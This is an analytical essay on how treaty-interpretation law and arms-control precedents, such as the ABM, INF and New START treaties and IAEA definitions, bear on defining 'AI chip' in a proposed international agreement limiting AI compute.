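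Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to give a term its ordinary meaning, in good faith, in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, and any statement by one party that the others accepted as related to the treaty. The interpreter must also consider the parties' later agreements about meaning, and later practice that shows they agree on it. If the parties intended a special meaning, it prevails. Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the negotiating record, either to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is still ambiguous or absurd after applying Article 31.

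These rules affect the MIRI draft because Scher and colleagues explain much of it in notes. For example, only the notes confine the post-training limit to models created before the agreement. If governments adopted only the articles, a party could cite the notes only as background under Article 32, and its opponent would reply that no government had written them. If governments also adopted the useful notes as an agreed statement, those notes would become part of the context for interpreting the agreement.

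The parties can also agree on a meaning later. According to the International Law Commission, such an agreement need not be legally binding for interpreters to take it into account, and a decision by a conference of the parties is enough if it expresses agreement in substance. Its weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is, but it may still not be conclusive, because an interpreter must consider it together with the treaty's text and purpose. The North American Free Trade Agreement removed that doubt by making its commission's interpretations binding on the tribunals that heard investors' claims. An agreement on AI could give the same force to joint decisions about what counts as a chip.

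The Commission presumes that parties who agree on a meaning intend to interpret the treaty, not amend it. They could plausibly interpret "integrated circuit" to include a processor that computes with light on a silicon chip, but reading 10^24 as 10^23 would amend the treaty.

### When an understanding is a reservation

Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a one-sided statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty in order to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. In an interpretative declaration, a state only explains what it takes a provision to mean. The International Law Commission notes that the Convention does not mention such declarations, so the Commission covered both reservations and declarations in a non-binding guide. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice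 on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) contains the full text.

Under the guide, a statement's intended legal effect determines what it is, and its title is only an indication. Consider three invented statements about the MIRI draft:

- "The United States understands that 'AI chip' does not include processors in its nuclear weapons laboratories." Nothing in the definition supports this exception, so the statement is a reservation.
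- "China understands that it may report each cluster's electricity use instead of its serial numbers, which is equivalent." The guide classes an offer to meet a duty by different but supposedly equivalent means as a reservation, even if the author believes in the substitute.
- "Japan understands that 'AI chip' does not include gaming cards." The draft covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" but also says that the term includes GPUs, so this could be an honest reading of an unclear text. If the draft named gaming cards, the same sentence would be a reservation.

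Japan's statement shows how a state can use vague definitions to narrow its own duties and call this interpretation. The other parties will struggle to prove otherwise.

A state can also declare that it consents to the treaty only if a term has a particular meaning. The guide calls this a conditional interpretative declaration and applies the rules on reservations to it.

#### Which reservations a state may make

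Article 19 permits a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation exempting weapons laboratories from a ban on large training runs would probably fail the last test. The guide treats an impermissible reservation as void even if nobody objects. The state that made the reservation remains a party without the benefit of it, unless that state has indicated that it does not want to be a party on those terms.

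An agreement on AI could avoid arguments about whether a reservation is compatible with its purpose by prohibiting all reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles. States would then call their statements understandings. The Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties presumes that such a statement is not a reservation, unless the state uses it to try to change its own obligations.

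#### Who has to accept them

Under Article 20 and the guide, the answer depends on the kind of treaty:

- In a treaty between two states, a state that asks for a change after signature is reopening the negotiation, and the guide does not count its request as a reservation.
- If a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the basis that all would apply the whole of it, every party must accept.
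- If the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept. The MIRI draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, so a French reservation would probably need approval from the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China.
- In other treaties, the reserving state becomes a party in relation to each state that accepts.

Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that accepts another state's reservation can rely on the same reservation against that state. If the United States excluded its weapons laboratories and China accepted, China could exclude its own in its relations with the United States.

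An objection to a reservation often has little effect. The treaty still takes effect between the two states unless the objecting state clearly opposes that, and the disputed provision does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. If the reservation only excluded something, the reserving state gets the exclusion it wanted. Under Article 22, a state can withdraw a reservation at any time. Article 23 requires reservations and objections to be in writing, and a state that makes a reservation on signing must confirm it when it ratifies.

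#### What silence means

A state accepts a reservation if it does not object within 12 months of receiving notice or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. The main exception is a treaty that founds an organisation. Once such a treaty is in force, the organisation's competent body must expressly accept the reservation. Silence about an interpretative declaration does not amount to approval.

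A government that receives an "understanding" therefore needs to decide whether it is actually a reservation before the 12 months for objecting to one end. The government can approve the statement, oppose it, or announce that it considers the statement a reservation. The International Law Commission also accepts that the other parties' silence may show agreement if one party openly applies its own reading for years and the circumstances call for a reaction.

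### The ABM Treaty dispute

In the 1980s a dispute over what the ABM Treaty allowed centred on an agreed statement about future technology. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III prohibited deploying such systems except at a few permitted sites. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems.

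In 1972, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could build a laser weapon to replace an interceptor missile, but both knew that someone might. Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty covered future systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for missiles, launchers or radars. Its stated aim was to ensure that the parties deployed ABM systems only as Article III allowed. If such a system were created, specific limitations on it would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement under the treaty's amendment article.

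In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the argument. On 14 October Secretary of State George Shultz called this broad reading fully justified but said that the programme would stay within the narrow reading.

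The difference mattered to weapons designers. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, argued that the narrow reading prevented tests of space-based rockets under real conditions and kept airborne sensors from reaching full performance in tests.

#### The case for the broad reading

Sofaer and his supporters argued that the word "currently" limited the definition to the technology of 1972. Article V used the same defined term, so on their reading its ban on space-based systems would not cover a laser.

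They also argued that the narrow reading made Agreed Statement D pointless. If the treaty already prohibited new kinds of system, the parties had no reason to promise talks about limiting them. The statement refers to systems that "are created in the future", and creating a system requires developing it.

Sofaer added that, according to the classified negotiating record, Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to ban future systems. The Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had told his parliament in 1972 that the treaty did not limit research and experimental work on missile defence.

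#### The case for the narrow reading

Opponents replied that Article II defined a system by its function, countering missiles, and that the word "currently" showed the parties expected the components to change.

They also explained the purpose of Agreed Statement D. The treaty allowed each side to develop and test fixed, land-based systems at its test ranges, so either could lawfully develop a ground-based laser. The statement ensured that neither side would deploy one before the two had agreed on limits. Its opening words refer to the Article III duty not to deploy, and that reference would make little sense if the duty did not cover new technology.

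The narrow reading also fits the treaty's purpose better. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the parties prohibited mobile and space-based systems to reduce "the pressures of technological change". An exemption for every new technology would have defeated that aim.

Officials told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on space-based systems extended to lasers. James Buckley, one of two senators who voted against the treaty, objected to it partly for that reason.

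#### How it ended

The narrow reading fits the text better because it gives every provision an effect. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, rejected the broad reading, while Paul Nitze, another member, came to support it. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and concluded in March 1987 that it did not support Sofaer. Congress then restricted spending to tests that fitted the narrow reading, which the Soviet government also defended. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and no international court ruled on the question.

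The drafters could have prevented most of this with one sentence saying that "ABM system" includes systems based on other physical principles. They promised to discuss future technology but did not say clearly what the parties could do in the meantime. The MIRI draft's statement that AI chips "may" include other hardware carries the same risk. An agreed statement on new devices should state the rule that applies until the talks succeed, such as counting a disputed processor towards the cluster limit.

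#### The demarcation agreements

The ABM Treaty left another boundary vague, because it limited defences against long-range missiles but not those against shorter-range ones, and gave no figures to separate them. In 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine drew up agreements to clarify the boundary, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

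According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the parties agreed that systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be outside the treaty, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. In the harder cases, where interceptors were faster, each country would still judge for itself whether its systems complied.

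The American and Russian presidents also reused the phrase from 1972, more carefully, in a joint statement in Public Papers of the Presidents (1997). The statement set out a rule against developing, testing or deploying space-based interceptors for shorter-range defence, or substitutes "based on other physical principles", so all three prohibitions applied directly to the new technology. But President Clinton never submitted the demarcation agreements to the Senate, and they never took effect. Governments that leave a definition to later statements risk losing the domestic support they need to adopt those statements.

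### The Senate's condition of 1988

The dispute also raised the question of whether, under the US Constitution, a later president could reinterpret the treaty on his own if officials had described it differently to the Senate in 1972. Sofaer had argued that such testimony did not necessarily bind the president.

The Senate gave its answer when it consented to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, on 27 May 1988. It attached a condition with these rules:

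- The United States must interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented.
- That understanding rests first on the text and the Senate's resolution, and then on what the president's representatives authoritatively told the Senate about the text's meaning.
- The president may adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passes a statute.
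- Where no shared understanding exists, US law governs the interpretation.

Reagan ratified the treaty but told the Senate that a condition could not reduce the president's constitutional powers. The two branches have not fully resolved that disagreement, but the Senate has repeated its position. Its *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, the committee's text for the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, affirms that the principles of the 1988 condition apply to all treaties.

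For an agreement on AI, the condition would give legal weight to officials' answers at committee hearings. If an official testified that "AI chip" covered optical processors, a later president could not easily tell American companies otherwise. But China would not have to accept that answer, because what one government tells its own legislature is weak evidence of what both governments meant.

A conflict could also arise in the other direction. Suppose officials told the Senate that gaming cards were AI chips, and the president later agreed with China that they were not. The agreement could count as an interpretation under international law while violating the Senate's condition. The United States could not rely on the condition to escape a duty it had accepted, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from citing its domestic law to excuse a breach.

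#### New START as a model

The Senate's New START resolution contains conditions that bind the president. One required him to consult senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before a joint US–Russian commission considered a proposal on whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. The consultation would address whether the proposal amounted to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. A similar condition in an AI agreement could cover proposals to reclassify a device.

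The president must include the Senate's understandings in the instrument of ratification, the document exchanged with the other party. One understanding stated that future long-range non-nuclear weapons that did not otherwise meet the treaty's definitions would not be "new kinds of strategic offensive arms". Another, on missiles launched from trains, widened the treaty's apparent coverage. A third denied that a Russian unilateral statement on missile defence imposed any legal obligation. A state can use an understanding to oppose another state's interpretation without delaying the treaty.

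The declarations express the Senate's intent without creating a duty. In one, the Senate said any agreement materially reinterpreting either side's obligations should come back to it for consent.

During the floor debate, Senator Bob Corker proposed an understanding that the preamble imposed no legal obligation on the United States (*Amendment No. 4904, as Modified*, Congressional Record, 2010). An interpreter could still use the preamble, because Article 31 makes it part of the context. Corker also proposed a condition requiring the president to tell Russia that American missile defences would not justify withdrawal. In January 2011, Russia's parliament attached contrary statements on the preamble and missile defence to its ratification law. The treaty entered into force the next month with the disagreement unresolved.

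In Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith called the limits on the president's power to interpret the treaty "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented". These limits protect the Senate's role, but similar ones would slow an AI agreement whose definitions need regular interpretation. The Senate could reduce the delay by approving in advance certain kinds of decisions that the president may accept, such as adding devices that pass an agreed test.

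### An understanding about "AI chip"

Suppose the United States and China conclude an agreement that uses the MIRI draft's definition of an AI chip. The United States ratifies with the understanding that "AI chip" includes any device able to do equivalent work. Three years later, a Chinese company sells an optical processor as fast as ten H100s and says the definition does not cover the processor because it is not an integrated circuit.

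The American statement widens the definition, so the United States is not using it to escape a duty. If the text allows the wider reading, which the draft's wording on repurposed hardware partly supports, the statement is an interpretative declaration. Otherwise, the United States is asking China to take on a new obligation, which a unilateral statement cannot create.

The table compares this statement with a narrow one that says gaming cards are not AI chips. The narrow statement is a reservation because the text of the treaty it is made under expressly includes gaming cards. The right-hand column applies to a treaty that has many parties, permits reservations and does not create an organisation.

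| China's response | "Any device able to do equivalent work is an AI chip" | "Gaming cards are not AI chips" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts in writing | The reading becomes an authentic interpretation of the two-party treaty, and the optical processor counts | Gaming cards fall outside the duties between the two states |
| Says nothing | The reading remains the American view, and China can still contest it | After the deadline, the same result as acceptance |
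| Objects | The treaty can still take effect, with the dispute on record | The duties do not apply to gaming cards between the two states; China can also refuse treaty relations |

If more states had joined the first treaty, all of them would have to approve the American reading before it could count as an agreement among the parties.

If other parties object or stay silent, the United States would still find it hard to argue that optical processors in its own data centres are not AI chips, because it has announced that equivalent devices are. Withdrawing the statement might not help, because the guide limits the effect of a withdrawal if other parties have relied on the statement. A broad understanding that no other party accepts may therefore mainly restrict the state that made it.

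China's own conduct could also change its position. If China declared its optical processors for several years and let inspectors count them, the United States could cite this as practice that showed agreement.

#### Bad and better wording

A weak version of the understanding might read:

> The Senate understands that "AI chip" should include equivalent devices.

"Should" could express a wish. The sentence doesn't specify what the devices must be equivalent to, whether it covers devices invented later, or whether it applies to China as well as the United States. It also presents the reading as the Senate's, although only the United States as a state can make a statement to another party.

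A better version would combine an understanding with a condition:

> Understanding: The United States understands that "AI chip" in Article II means any device, whatever physical principle it uses and whenever it was invented, that can perform the calculations used to train or run AI models at or above the level in Annex A. This meaning applies equally to every Party. Condition: The President shall not exchange instruments of ratification until every other Party has confirmed in writing that it shares this understanding.

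Under this condition, a party cannot leave the question open by staying silent. A written confirmation would make the understanding part of the treaty's context under Article 31, much like the notes on future technologies that Washington and Moscow exchanged before the Senate voted on the INF Treaty. Requiring confirmation would also let China refuse or ask for something in return, so the negotiators should settle the meaning before signature if they can. The condition suits an agreement with a few parties better than one with a hundred.

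### Executive agreements and political commitments

The president can also conclude a binding international agreement without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. American lawyers call this an executive agreement. In international law it is still a treaty, because the Vienna Convention applies to binding written agreements between states "whatever [their] particular designation". The same rules on interpretation, reservations and silence therefore apply.

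In domestic law, however, an agreement made without a Senate resolution has no Senate understandings and no shared understanding to which the 1988 condition could apply. If Congress approves the agreement by statute, it can include its own interpretation or limits in that statute. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles by joint resolution. If the president relies only on his own powers, a successor has more freedom under domestic law to reinterpret the agreement.

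US law prohibits the president from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from Congress. The New START resolution went further and declared that such a commitment requires a treaty. It is unclear whether limits on chips would count as limits on armaments, but the argument that they would is stronger for a military laboratory's cluster than for a commercial one.

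A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so a reservation to it would have no legal effect. Governments can still define its terms precisely. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, limited Iran's enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and a joint commission later decided that certain material Iran could not readily recover did not count toward the limit. Such decisions need no ratification. A political commitment is also easier to abandon than a treaty, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

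The commitment must at least be in writing. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described, so there is no agreed wording to which either government could attach its own reading.

A written political commitment can also help to interpret an existing treaty. The International Law Commission does not require that an agreement on a treaty's meaning be legally binding, so a joint communiqué stating that optical processors are AI chips could influence a later ruling. The communiqué would have to express a common position on what the treaty means, so a temporary arrangement not to apply the treaty to the processors would not be enough.

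### How China attaches declarations

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify important treaties. Its ratification decision can include declarations and reservations, which the government then communicates to the other parties or to the treaty's depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the official records. Unlike the US Senate, the Standing Committee does not usually confront the government in public, so these statements normally express a position the government already holds.

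Some interpretive statements concern inspections. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, China declared that states should not abuse challenge inspections to harm the security of countries that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. It might well say the same about inspections of data centres. A statement that only warned against abuse would do little legal harm, but one that reserved a right to refuse inspections China considered abusive would be a reservation.

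China has also used a declaration to state its reading of a treaty that bans most reservations. When it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, it declared that ships' right to pass through territorial waters did not stop a coastal state from requiring foreign warships to seek approval or give notice first. The United States and several other maritime powers reject that reading.

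China often refuses to let other states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and it made a reservation to that effect when it joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. If a computing agreement relied on a court to settle doubtful cases under a definition, those cases might therefore never get a ruling. China also commonly states whether a treaty applies to Hong Kong and Macao. Under the 2011 guide, a statement that excludes part of a state's territory from some of a treaty's provisions is a reservation. If China joined the agreement but exempted Hong Kong's data centres from the duty to declare clusters, the other parties would therefore normally have 12 months to object.

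## When a treaty omits a class of technology

An understanding about "AI chip" can fill a gap only if someone notices the gap before ratification. In three nuclear agreements, the negotiators left something out or chose words that also fitted a later invention:

- New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, did not define missile launchers on trains.
- The INF Treaty of 1987 defined a cruise missile in words that also describe an armed drone.
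- The definition that underlies inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) omitted neptunium and americium, two elements that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

### New START and missile trains

New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The launchers included those for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Two definitions in the treaty's protocol mattered for trains:

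- An "ICBM launcher" is a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM".
- A "mobile launcher of ICBMs" is the mechanism that raises and fires the missile, together with "the self-propelled device on which it is mounted".

A lorry is self-propelled, but a railway wagon needs a locomotive.

The 1991 START treaty explicitly covered missile trains. Its definitions annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, classifies mobile launchers as road-mobile or rail-mobile, and the rail-mobile kind includes "the railcar or flatcar on which it is mounted". Each side could keep no more than 125 spare missiles and 18 spare launchers for its trains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The Soviet Union had put the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, on trains in the 1980s. Russia later retired these trains and closed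 their last base in 2007. Neither country had missile trains when they negotiated New START, and they left the old terms out.

#### The argument that trains escaped

Eighteen days after the signing, Ford (2010), in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, argued that Russia might now be free to build as many missile trains as it liked. Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute in Washington, reasoned as follows:

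- A launcher on a wagon is not self-propelled, so it is not a "mobile launcher".
- The protocol uses that term to define deployed and non-deployed mobile launchers, so a launcher on a wagon is neither.
- The negotiators specified which mobile launchers count, which suggests that other mobile launchers do not.

Ford feared that Russia could keep uncounted launchers and armed missiles close together and combine them within hours. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* concluded that the treaty appeared to place no limits on missile trains, and that the old limits, definitions and verification provisions for them were gone.

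#### The argument that the general definition covered them

Defenders of the treaty relied on its functional definition of a launcher. They argued that a launcher on a rail wagon contains, prepares and launches an ICBM, so it counts towards the limit of 800. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) also explains that the text doesn't mention trains because Article III lists the types that each side had at signature, which included no trains. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in June 2010 that any future rail-launched missiles would be subject to the treaty, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

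This is the better reading. Ford's inference about the negotiators' intentions depends on his claim that the protocol gives no general definition of deployed and non-deployed launchers. But he quotes general definitions of both in the same article. If every ICBM launcher counts, the narrower term only determines which launchers are subject to the special rules for mobile ones.

The gap was in those special rules, which did not say when a launcher on a railway wagon would become subject to the treaty. Under Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, a new mobile launcher becomes subject to the treaty when it first leaves the factory, and a silo launcher when its door is first installed and closed. A launcher on a railway wagon is neither. Russia would have had to count its trains, but the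 two countries would still have had to agree on how to inspect them.

#### The Senate's understanding

The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Its resolution, published by the U.S. Senate (2010), contains an understanding on missile trains in four parts:

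- Any ballistic missile launched from a train with a range above 5,500 kilometres "would be an ICBM" for the purposes of the treaty, including its numerical limits.
- The launching mechanism and "the railcar or flatcar on which it is mounted" would together be an "ICBM launcher", also subject to the limits.
- If either party produced such a system, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, would "address the application of other parts" of the treaty to it. These include the rules on counting, basing, elimination, data and inspections.
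- If the commission's agreement created rights or duties that differed significantly from those for a "mobile launcher", it would count as an amendment and need the Senate's consent.

The second part repeats the 1991 definition almost word for word. The understanding was one-sided, so it could bind Russia only if Russia agreed to it. Russia later worked on a new missile train, the Barguzin, but reportedly shelved it in 2017, so the commission never had to decide the question. The omission led to several months of argument and a paragraph in the resolution.

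Ford also noticed that New START did not limit spare missiles, whereas the 1991 treaty had capped those for mobile launchers at 250. He worried that a launcher could travel with several reloads. The Congressional Research Service considered this scenario no longer credible, because Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year and had never practised reloading in the field. The parties also recorded each spare missile's serial number, restricted where it could be kept and updated their database when it moved. An agreement on AI could similarly register chips outside clusters without limiting their number.

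### "New kinds" of strategic arms

New START's negotiators expected that some new weapons might not fit its definitions. Under Article V, a party that believes "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" may raise the matter in the joint commission. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* distinguishes a new *type*, such as a new model of ICBM, from a new *kind*, a long-range offensive weapon that does not meet any of the definitions. A new type counts automatically, but the treaty requires only discussion of a new kind. The country deploying it must try to resolve any dispute in the commission but need not delay deployment in the meantime.

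In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons. The table applies the treaty's definitions to five of them.

| System | What it is | Does it fit a definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Land-based ballistic missile with ten or more warheads | Yes, as a new type of ICBM |
| Avangard | Hypersonic glider carried by a ballistic missile | Yes, because the missile carrying it is an ICBM |
| Kinzhal | Ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft | No; the missile is not land-based and the aircraft is not a heavy bomber |
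| Burevestnik | Ground-launched cruise missile with a nuclear engine | No; it is not a ballistic missile |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead | No; it is not a missile |

Russia accepted that Sarmat and Avangard would count under the treaty, and it showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. Its officials said some of the other systems fell outside the treaty's definitions. American and Russian experts began to discuss the new weapons that year, though the State Department official who announced the talks did not say whether they took place in the commission. The Russian ambassador in Washington said his country had no interest in extending the treaty to new kinds of weapons. He added that if the two sides negotiated a new treaty to include them, Russia would insist on discussing American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons too (Congressional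 Research Service).

The United States had helped to keep the clause narrow because it wanted the option of building non-nuclear weapons itself. It had told Russia its position on these weapons during the negotiations, and the Senate later repeated it. Russia later based its argument on the definitions too, although Burevestnik and Poseidon are nuclear weapons.

The new weapons then became an issue in the debate over extending New START. Some American analysts wanted to extend the treaty first and negotiate about the weapons afterwards, since most would not be in service until late in the 2020s. Others opposed any extension unless Russia agreed to count them. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed, without adding the new weapons. The extension preserved the limits on the much larger existing forces. Russia suspended its participation in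 February 2023, mainly over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without any agreement on the new weapons.

### The INF Treaty and armed drones

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A ground-launched cruise missile fell under the ban if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle".

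While the Senate was considering the INF Treaty in 1988, some senators asked whether it would ban a missile armed with a laser or a microwave device. They did not want to rely on the administration's assurances because the ABM dispute was still unresolved. On 12 May, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged notes confirming that the treaty applied to missiles in the ranges it covered, whether their weapons used existing or future technology. The notes defined a weapon as any device designed to damage or destroy its target. Settling the question in advance caused a short delay.

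The question of pilotless aircraft did not come up when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched cruise missiles of intermediate range. In 2000, when the US Air Force planned to put missiles on its Predator drone, government lawyers had to decide whether this would make the drone a banned cruise missile. They concluded that it would not, and the United States began using armed drones the following year.

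Russia later accused the United States of violating the treaty with these drones. The charge had a real basis in the text, because a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has no pilot on board, flies on wings under its own power, can travel well over 500 kilometres and releases weapons. The broad definition of a weapon in the 1988 notes strengthened the Russian argument.

The United States replied that a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone takes off from a runway, comes back and lands. This fits the ordinary meaning of "missile" and also the parties' conduct, since Russia was developing armed drones of its own. But the definition does not exclude vehicles that can return. The 1991 START treaty would have supported the American argument better, because its definition of a cruise missile begins with "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled weapon-delivery vehicle".

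The treaty collapsed mainly over a Russian cruise missile, not over drones. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing the missile at prohibited ranges, and Russia responded with its complaints about drones, target missiles and a missile-defence site in Romania. In February 2019, after Washington announced that it would withdraw, Russia's defence ministry called on the Americans to destroy their attack drones. The United States left the treaty that August. The loose definition had given Russia a plausible counter-accusation, which made it easier to present the collapse as a quarrel between two violators.

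Adding "not designed to return" to the treaty's definition of a cruise missile would have excluded reusable drones, but a manufacturer could then have avoided the limits by fitting a cruise missile with landing gear. The wording would also be hard to apply to some newer attack drones, which can dive into a target or fly home if they find none. Broad terms would cause the same difficulty in an AI agreement. If gaming cards in neighbouring homes count together as a cluster, a government accused of hiding a data centre could respond that its accuser has clusters in its apartment blocks.

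### Neptunium and americium

The IAEA's 1956 founding statute calls the material most directly usable in weapons "special fissionable material". The definition lists plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and it allows the agency's Board of Governors to add other materials.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of special fissionable material does not include neptunium-237 or americium, which form in nuclear reactors. A bare sphere of about 60 kilograms of neptunium can sustain a chain reaction, only slightly more than the amount of highly enriched uranium required. In 1998 the US Department of Energy declassified the fact that both elements could be used in a nuclear explosive. A state without nuclear weapons was still forbidden to make a bomb from them, but it could separate neptunium from spent fuel without accounting for it to inspectors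 as it would have to for plutonium.

In September 1999 the board approved voluntary arrangements instead of adding either element. States would report their exports and stocks of separated neptunium. Inspectors would check that reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, were operating as declared and not secretly extracting neptunium. The agency planned less monitoring for americium because it considered the risk even lower.

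There were good reasons for this restraint. Little separated neptunium existed outside the nuclear-armed states, and americium is hard to use in a weapon because it gives off a lot of heat and radiation. Millions of household smoke detectors also contain tiny amounts of americium. A formal addition to the definition would not have taken effect everywhere at once, because under the standard safeguards agreement, a material that the board adds later counts for a state only when that state accepts the change.

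No state is publicly known to have made a bomb from either element, so the arrangement has worked so far with little burden. But a state planning to misuse neptunium has the most reason not to report it. Neptunium also accumulates slowly in reactors whose locations inspectors mostly know, while a chip factory can start producing a new processor in large numbers within a year or two. Voluntary reporting would suit a computing technology that exists only in laboratories, but the parties would need to make reporting compulsory before mass production began.

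### How tribunals read old words

When a treaty does not mention a new technology, a court may still apply the treaty's existing words to it. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica the right to navigate freely on the San Juan River "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua, which owns the river, argued that "objetos" meant goods, so Costa Rican boats could carry merchandise but not tourists. Costa Rica translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce".

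The court accepted Costa Rica's translation in 2009 and held that "commerce" now includes carrying paying passengers, whatever the word meant in 1858. It reasoned that parties who use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration must know that its meaning is likely to change, so a court should generally presume that they intended this. Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result more cautiously. Costa Rican companies had carried tourists for years without a Nicaraguan protest, and he thought this practice showed agreement.

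The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) followed similar reasoning in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* later that year. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open its market for "sound recording distribution services", which it argued covered only physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body found the words "sound recording" and "distribution" generic enough to include music sent over the internet. It added that if such words kept the meaning they had when each country made its promise, identical promises could mean different things for countries that joined in different years.

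A serious objection to this method is that governments consent to particular obligations, and a court that updates the meaning of a word may impose one they would have refused. The presumption therefore depends on the parties having chosen a general word. A tribunal could read "computing device" to include machines not yet invented, but it could not extend a number or a product name in the same way.

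#### Why an AI agreement could not rely on a court

The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1986, and China usually opts out of it too. New START had no court, only the joint commission, where either side could block a decision. Even the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

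Without a court, each government decides for itself what the treaty's words mean. A government that wants a new processor counted can cite the 2009 cases, but the other government can answer that "integrated circuit" was never a generic term and continue building.

Court cases also take years. Costa Rica brought its case in September 2005 and waited almost four years for the judgment. The WTO dispute lasted two years and eight months from the first American request for consultations to the Appellate Body's report. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to less than a sixtieth of its starting level during a case as long as Costa Rica's. A ruling that the treaty had always covered a new processor would come long after its owner had used it to train models.

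### What a gap can lead to

The most direct danger is that countries will lawfully build up the technology a treaty omits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers. The major navies then competed in building cruisers of almost exactly that size, until Britain, Japan and the United States limited those as well in 1930. Similarly, NVIDIA recently designed chips for China to stay below American export limits. The effect could be stronger under a compute agreement, because a cap on ordinary accelerators would make any uncounted alternative more valuable.

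A gap also supports the inference that whatever the parties did not list is permitted. The *Lotus* case of 1927 gives this argument some force, because the Permanent Court of International Justice held that one cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. But in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, its successor, the ICJ, refused to read a treaty narrowly merely because it limited a state's sovereignty. Ford's argument about trains shows how a specific definition can weaken a general one beside it. The 28-nanometre limit in the MIRI draft could have the same effect as "self-propelled" in New START.

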